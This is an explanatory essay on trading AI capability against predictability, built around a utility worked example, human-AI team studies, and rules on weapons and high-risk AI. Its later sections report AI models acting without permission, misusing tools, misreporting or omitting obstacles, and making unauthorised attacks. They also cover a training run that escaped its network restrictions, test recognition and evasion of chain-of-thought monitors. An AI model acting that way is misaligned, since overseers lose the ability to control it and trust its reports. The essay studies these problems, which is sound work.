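Suppose the person never makes a mistake. She gains 1 point for a correct answer, loses 1 point for an error, and loses half a point whenever she solves a case herself. She should accept the system's answer when it has at least a 75% chance of being right. If an error loses her 5 points, the threshold rises to about 92%. If an error loses her 1 point but she gets only 80% of cases right herself, the threshold falls to 55%.

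When a user accepts some of a system's answers and solves the other cases herself regardless of what it suggests, the system's accuracy matters only on the answers she accepts. If a developer can't make the system accurate everywhere, the user and system together lose nothing when it gets worse on cases she would solve anyway. They gain when it gives more correct answers that she can safely accept.

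### A worked example

In this invented example, a firm has 100 cases and an employee who solves every case correctly. Each correct answer earns 1 point, each error subtracts *β* points, and each case she solves herself subtracts *λ* points. The strong system is right on 95 cases, but she can't predict which 5 it will get wrong, so she accepts all its answers. The weak system is right on only 85, but all 15 errors are among 20 cases that she can recognise beforehand. She solves those 20 herself and accepts the system's answers to the other 80. The strong system is therefore worth 95 − 5*β* points, and the weak one is worth 80 + 20(1 − *λ*) = 100 − 20*λ*.

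With *λ* at 0.5, the weak system is worth 90 points, and the two tie when *β* is 1. Changing one assumption at a time moves the tie:

| Change | Strong system | Weak system | Weak system wins if *β* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 − 5*β* | 90 | 1 |
| Strong system is 99% accurate | 99 − *β* | 90 | 9 |
| Strong system is 99.9% accurate | 99.9 − 0.1*β* | 90 | 99 |
| Employee misses 3 of the weak system's errors | 95 − 5*β* | 88.5 − 3*β* | 3.25 |

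In the first case, the weak system is worth more than the strong one as soon as an error loses more points than a right answer earns. It makes three times as many errors, but none of them reach the final decision. Its value depends on how much work it leaves the employee, not on its accuracy. It could be right on 80 cases or on 99 and still be worth 90 points, as long as she had to solve the same 20.

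The second and third cases quantify the argument that capability eventually makes predictability unnecessary. If a right answer is worth $10, an error must cost more than $90 for the weak system to be worth more than one that is 99% accurate, and more than $990 if the stronger system is 99.9% accurate. Few homework errors cost that much, but a wrong drug dose can.

In the fourth case, three of the weak system's errors look like ordinary cases, so the employee solves 17 cases and accepts 83 answers, three of them wrong. The tie moves from 1 to 3.25. If she missed five errors, the weak system would never be the better choice, because she would accept as many wrong answers as with the strong system and do extra work. The weak system's advantage therefore depends heavily on whether people recognise the bad cases, which they often fail to do.

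The employee can also stop using the strong system and solve all 100 cases herself, which is worth 50 points. When *β* exceeds 9, that is more than she would get by accepting every answer from the 95% system. She then gains nothing from the strong system, but the weak one still saves her the work of solving 80 cases.

A firm that has both systems could use the weak one for the 80 safe cases and the strong one for the other 20, of which the strong one would get about one wrong. This combination is worth 99 − *β* points and needs no human work. It beats the strong system alone for any value of *β*, and it beats the weak system with the employee's help when *β* is below 9.

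### Training a model for the team's score

Bansal and colleagues tested whether training a model for the team's score gives better results than training it for accuracy. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones, two on credit applications, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital. On each, they trained a linear model and a small neural network in both ways. The experiment had no human participants and instead used a simulated person who followed the acceptance formula. In the main comparison, they assumed that this person never errs, and set *λ* to 0.5 and *β* to 1.

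Expected team utility, the score used in training, rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons, while accuracy fell in 11. On the MIMIC hospital data, the linear model's utility rose by 0.066 points per case and its accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points. On Scenario1, an artificial dataset designed to illustrate the idea, the linear model's accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points, and its utility rose by 0.102 points according to the paper's results table but 0.082 according to the text.

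When Bansal and colleagues scored the decisions on actual outcomes, the team did worse in 9 of the 12 comparisons, including all eight on real data. The linear model's score on MIMIC fell from 0.800 to 0.765. They attribute the discrepancy to a well-known mismatch in machine learning between training objectives and final measures.

The expected utility calculation may explain much of this result. It scores an accepted answer by the probability the model gave to the correct option, not by whether the answer was right. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, accepting these answers earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. Expected utility instead counts 0.6 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one, which averages 0.36. If the model reported 100% confidence in the same answers, the average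 would be 0.6. The measure therefore rewards overconfidence, and it can score a useful model below a person working alone, who earns 0.5.

This seems to have happened on one of the credit datasets, FICO. The linear model trained for accuracy had an expected utility of 0.487. Training for the team's score then produced a model that was always uncertain, so the simulated person solved every case and expected utility rose to 0.5. But the score on actual outcomes fell from 0.575 to 0.5, because the person no longer had the model's help. The same thing happened on the reoffending data.

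Bansal and colleagues also simplified each dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the linear model with the best actual outcomes. On new cases from the four real datasets, the results ranged from a loss of 0.016 points to a gain of 0.007. These experiments therefore give little evidence that giving up accuracy would help designers in practice, even though the reasoning behind the model is sound.

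A higher penalty for errors didn't generally help the retrained models either. On MIMIC, the linear model's gain in expected utility fell from 0.066 at a *β* of 1 to 0.008 at 3 and zero at 5. In the worked example, the weak system's lead grows with the penalty because its 80 accepted answers are all correct. Real models rarely have such an error-free region, so as the penalty rises, the person takes over more cases whichever model she uses.

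### An experiment in which the weaker system helped more

There is better evidence from an experiment with real people. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, asked 110 people which of four colours was the most common in a moving pattern of dots. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer and confidence of a simulated AI, and could then change their minds. The AIs differed in accuracy and in discrimination, measured here as the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one:

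| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

People did better with the system that was right 55% of the time than with three systems that were right 66% of the time. They could tell when to ignore it, and their own answers were often right.

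Each group had only 21 to 23 people, who saw the correct answer after every trial. The winning system's confidence was almost perfectly informative, unlike that of the agents in the airline tests by Rabanser and colleagues. Li and Steyvers also show mathematically that the reversal disappears when the person is only guessing, because she should then accept every answer, which always makes the more accurate system the better choice.

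### Whether people can use stated confidence

Bansal and colleagues assume that the system's confidence is accurate and that users take it at face value. But users can learn to correct for confidence that is wrong in a consistent way. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI's answers were right from its confidence alone, with feedback after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When the AI was right more often at low confidence than at high confidence, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

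Practice worked because the confidence scores contained so much information. Someone who used them perfectly would have been right 97% of the time.

When chatbots express confidence, they often do so in words. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o add such wording to its answers to exam questions. Across five languages, about 15% of the answers it worded as certain or nearly certain were wrong, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. For a person who never errs and loses half a point by solving a case, accepting answers that are right 85% of the time is worthwhile only if *β* is at most about 2.3. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

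### Human errors and the cost of checking

The model also assumes that the person is equally accurate on every case. That assumption favours the weak system if the cases it leaves to her are also hard for people. In the worked example, if the employee gets 2 of the 20 cases wrong, the two systems tie at a *β* of about 2.3 instead of 1. If she gets 5 wrong, the weak system is never worth more, because her errors replace the ones she avoided.

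Her time may also become more expensive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the cost of automation falling while the cost of checking rises, because experts are scarce and feedback can be slow. Some tasks may then no longer be worth checking, and companies come under pressure to use AI without checking its work. In the worked example, the weak system is the better choice at any error penalty *β* when *λ* is 0.25, but only at a *β* above 3 when *λ* is 1. Expensive human work therefore makes the strong system more attractive, even though nobody can foresee its errors.

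People can also check an answer without redoing the whole case. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker chooses how thoroughly to check. Obvious errors are easy to find, but subtler ones may require recalculation or an expert. Suppose the employee could spend 0.05 points per case on a quick look that catches four of the strong system's five errors, and then solve those four cases herself. The strong system would be worth 92 − *β*, and the weak one would be worth more only if *β* exceeded 2. Quick checks therefore reduce the value of knowing beforehand where errors will be.

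In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much of a system's output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors to 1%. He tested four language models on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund. With a plain version that stated no confidence, a person would have to review everything. A version that cited its sources and stated its confidence reduced the review to 49%, although it was slightly less accurate (94.8% compared with 96.2%). It kept errors within the limit in 17 of 20 combinations of model and task. Having the model check its own work reduced the review to 44%, but took nearly twice as long and met the limit in only 16 combinations.

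This result resembles the worked example, with a small loss of accuracy and about half the human work. However, this was a small study by one independent researcher, and the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Many of the documents were also synthetic and cleaner than real ones.

### When a team can beat its better member

In the worked example, the employee makes no mistakes, so a system can reduce her workload but can't make the final decisions more accurate than hers. If the person and the system both make mistakes, the two together may be more accurate than either alone, but only under certain conditions.

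Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove two limits on how well a person and a system can perform as a team. They assume that the team's error rate on each kind of case lies between the person's and the system's. The team then can't beat its better member if each member's error rate is the same across all kinds of case, or if one member is at least as good as the other on every kind. A system that fails at random is therefore a poor partner for a person who is equally accurate on all kinds of case.

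A person and a program can do better together than the program alone if their errors vary enough from case to case. Donahue and colleagues imagine a doctor and a program that grade the severity of a disease, with average errors of 0.75 and 0.5 grades. In one version, the doctor is off by 1 grade and the program by 0.35 on half the cases, and they are off by 0.5 and 0.65 on the rest. Together they are off by 0.53 grades on average, which is worse than the program alone. In another version, their individual averages are the same, but the doctor is off by 1.15 and the program by 0.2 on half the cases, and they are off by 0.35 and 0.8 on the rest. With influence divided between them in the same way, their combined error falls to 0.45, which is better than the program alone.

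This improvement leaves some patients worse off. In the second version, the team's error on the cases the doctor grades best is 0.46, up from 0.35 when she works alone. Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any team that beats both its members does no better than the unaided person on at least one kind of case. If the kinds of case correspond to groups of patients, a hospital has to decide whether this is fair.

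These results also complicate the case for difficulty concordance. People can most easily foresee a system's errors when it fails on the cases they find hard, but those are the cases where they can help least. A team can still succeed if each member is better on some of the cases. In another example, the doctor and the program both do worse on the same half of the cases, but the program is better than the doctor on that half and the doctor is better on the other.

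When a person and an AI system disagree, calibration alone doesn't tell a team which to follow. Suppose a system gives 100 diagnoses at 95% confidence and 95 are right. A doctor disagrees with ten of them. If those ten include all five errors, the system is right on only half of the disputed cases. If they include none, following the doctor adds ten errors. The system's confidence is the same in both situations. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a general version of this for yes-or-no questions. Any fixed rule for combining calibrated forecasts will sometimes do worse than the least accurate forecaster, unless it practically always follows the same one.

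The theorem allows a member who is completely certain to overrule the other. The employee in the worked example can be that certain about her 20 cases. A team can also learn whom to follow from records of how both members did on the same cases. The result concerns the worst possible situation, so it doesn't show how often such rules fail.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) derives a threshold for the correlation between team members' errors. The correlation is 1 if both members always fail on the same cases and 0 if their failures are unrelated. Above the threshold, no rule based on the members' answers and confidence can beat the better member. In data on 4,000 pairings of a person and an image classifier, teams below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average. Teams above it gained 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

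The formulas should be used with caution. The threshold is about 0.5 when both members are right about half the time, and Guo and colleagues say the formula is exact only near that level. For two members who are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives a threshold of 3.2, although no correlation can exceed 1. When the better member is 99% accurate, the paper's minimum gain can be larger than its maximum, and both can exceed the one percentage point of improvement that is possible. The data do support the simpler conclusion that shared errors limit what a team can achieve.

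Guo and colleagues exclude badly miscalibrated language models from their results. They also exclude conversations in which a person and a system reach an answer that neither had at the start, so teams that discuss a case might do better than these limits suggest.

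## What deployers and rule-makers have chosen

Companies, armed forces and legislators have to choose between capability and predictability without knowing most of the quantities in such formulas. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a model because it was worse at staying within the limits users had set, even though it was better at finishing difficult tasks. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released another model that was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Rules on weapons and on high-risk AI require predictability more directly, but don't specify how much is enough.

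### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out complex tasks with less human help. The company had planned to release it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI called some of this behaviour deceptive and found more of it than in the model's predecessor.

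When OpenAI withheld the model, it gave up an improvement in what it calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, she explained that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

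Suppose a company gives an agent 100 tasks, and the agent meets an obstacle in 20 of them. Fifteen of the obstacles are technical faults, such as a failed download, which the agent is free to work around. In the other five tasks, it lacks permission to continue. An agent that stops at every obstacle completes 80 tasks. One that works around every obstacle completes all 100, but takes five actions that nobody authorised. The company wants the agent to complete 95 tasks and ask about the other five, so the agent must be able to tell a fault from a prohibition. If it can't, training it to stop more often sacrifices useful work, as training a model to abstain does.

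OpenAI's decision reflected more than a preference for predictability, since an agent that exceeded its authority on every task would be easy to predict and still unfit for release. The model's inaccurate reports are more directly a prediction problem, because users who can't foresee what an agent will do have to rely on its account of what it did. Neither Mint nor Rai gives figures for how often the model misbehaved, so outsiders can't judge how much capability OpenAI gave up or how much control it gained in return.

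The decision also fitted the company's public statements. Rai notes that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures.

### What the earlier scope tests had found

Weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported great progress on the same problem. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, never did.

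Yet the UK's AI Security Institute ranked the two models in the opposite order in its own simulations. Mint reports that the institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. Both findings can be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. But a company that had seen only OpenAI's result would have had little reason to expect the institute's.

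On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Even within one setting, an observed failure rate of 0% leaves some doubt. A model that exceeds its authority in 3% of cases has about a 5% chance of completing 100 independent trials without doing so. If customers then gave it 10,000 similar tasks, it would exceed its authority in about 300.

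### Training without internet access

After an incident on 20 September, OpenAI had separately paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions. A research model in training, which was supposed to work offline, got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company said this model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

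By 17 November, OpenAI had resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This follows the third view, keeping the strong system and limiting where it works. Models trained this way can't practise on live websites, but they should have fewer opportunities to reach other people's computers. However, the September run was also supposed to be offline, so the protection depends largely on whether the new barrier is harder to get around. The delay in stopping that run also shows that an alert has limited use unless someone acts on it quickly.

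### A cheaper model beside the flagship

In the weeks after GPT-6 Astra's launch, OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol, the model that solved 98.7% of the Bangla planning problems. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* presents it as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol rather than a replacement for the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and compares it with GPT-6 Astra, which remained on sale. OpenAI promoted the new model mainly on its price.

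Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra* lists Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Astra at $10 and $50. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write. OpenAI says Sol matches Astra on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of complex software engineering, and nearly matches it on computer use and professional work.

A customer who chooses Sol may therefore give up a little capability for a large saving. For a job that needs one million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, Astra would cost $20 and Sol $4. The $16 saved would pay for 20 minutes of checking by an employee who costs $48 an hour. That could make Sol the safer choice for work that is easy to check, even if its errors are no easier to predict.

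OpenAI also says that GPT-6.1 Sol makes fewer factual errors than GPT-6 Sol, but that does not establish whether users can tell where the errors will occur. The release is therefore evidence that customers will give up some capability for a lower price, but not that they will do so for predictability.

### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both give better results on demanding tasks while producing fewer tokens. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI also claims the models' slides, documents and spreadsheets follow users' directions more closely. OpenAI also said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

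The safety results were more mixed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as summarized in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

Such omissions make an agent's work much harder to check. Suppose a user asks an agent to update 200 customer records and it can't open 12 of them. If it reports those 12, she can deal with them herself, but if it says only that it has finished, she has to check all 200 to find them.

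OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported on its work, but it evidently didn't require its next release to match GPT-6 Astra in every respect. GPT-6.2 may still report more accurately than GPT-6.1 Astra. But the comparisons Mowshowitz relays are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how far OpenAI corrected the fault.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look more reliable in testing than it is in use. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Such monitors are a kind of external predictor, valuable because they can raise an alarm before any harm occurs.

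Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects that similar alignment scores amount to losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the situations models face to become harder as models improve. He also argues that OpenAI has no apparent plan to keep monitoring useful. But he credits the company with reporting its results plainly, and accepts that monitors which see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch specific attempts at sabotage or escape. He expects future Astra models to always recognise tests, but bases this forecast on a few releases.

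OpenAI accepted some restrictions on its new models. It found that they were easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, so it adjusted when they refuse. According to Mowshowitz, this only partly solved the problem. Stricter refusals would probably also turn away some legitimate users. The company also says it applied its strongest safeguards yet.

Commercial pressure may have influenced the decision to release the model. Bloomberg describes a heated contest between OpenAI and Anthropic for business customers, and the launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. These circumstances gave OpenAI more reason to avoid another long delay, but they don't prove that it lowered its standards.

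### Rules for autonomous weapons

Military rules address predictability more explicitly. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it.

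The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, which is a kind of operating range. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of a similar standard when it continued without asking. A weapon that breaks off may let a target escape, and the directive permits this loss in exchange for control. The military must also retest a weapon's critical safety features after later changes to it, which reduces the risk that an update will introduce errors its operators don't expect.

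In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called on governments to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Under the laws of war, commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate civilian harm, and they can't make those judgements about an attack whose effects they can't foresee. On this view, higher average accuracy would not make an unpredictable weapon acceptable.

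The United States has resisted a new binding treaty, arguing that existing law, properly applied, is enough. Its directive relies on testing and senior officials' approval instead of a general ban. Supporters and opponents of a treaty agree that commanders need to anticipate what a weapon will do. They disagree about whether a military can be trusted to decide for itself when a weapon is predictable enough, especially if it fears an enemy will field a more capable one.

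### Consistent performance under the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design them to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifetime. Like aviation's rules, the law requires both good and consistent performance.

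A system's accuracy can stay steady over time even when no one can predict which cases it will get wrong. If a hiring program assesses 90% of applications correctly every month, but its errors fall on different kinds of applicant each time, an employer can't tell which assessments to check.

Article 13 of the same law comes closer to what the employer needs. Developers have to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, along with known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. If the program does worse on scanned documents, the employer can send those to a person. But developers can warn only about patterns they have found or could foresee. The law also sets no general figure for appropriate accuracy, so it can cover many uses but leaves room for dispute about what it requires.

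### When people accept less foreseeable errors

Some businesses adopt the strongest available model immediately. The developers of Devin, an AI agent that writes and tests software, said they were integrating GPT-6 Astra on the day of its launch. They reported state-of-the-art results on their internal testing benchmark and said the videos the agent made of its tests were noticeably easier to follow. OpenAI published these comments to promote the model, so the comments are weak evidence of how it performs for customers in general. In this use, people can inspect the result before relying on it.

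A software company can accept errors that an army should not, partly because programmers can check code and reject faulty work before anyone runs it, while a missile strike on the wrong building cannot be undone. The break-even calculation supports the same conclusion, and most teams in the survey of agents in production limited what their powerful models could do.

The same model can be used with or without human review before its work takes effect. A user can read a draft report from GPT-6.2 Astra before sending it to a client. But if she also lets the model change live records or contact other companies, it may do harm before she sees anything. Its tendency not to mention obstacles then matters more, because she may not learn that there is something to correct.

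Liability gives companies another reason to care about errors they can't foresee, as Air Canada's case showed. It is less evident as a motive in OpenAI's decisions. Jain cited safety and alignment to explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Once a model is public, OpenAI no longer chooses its tasks, and many of the people harmed by its errors had no part in the decision to release it.
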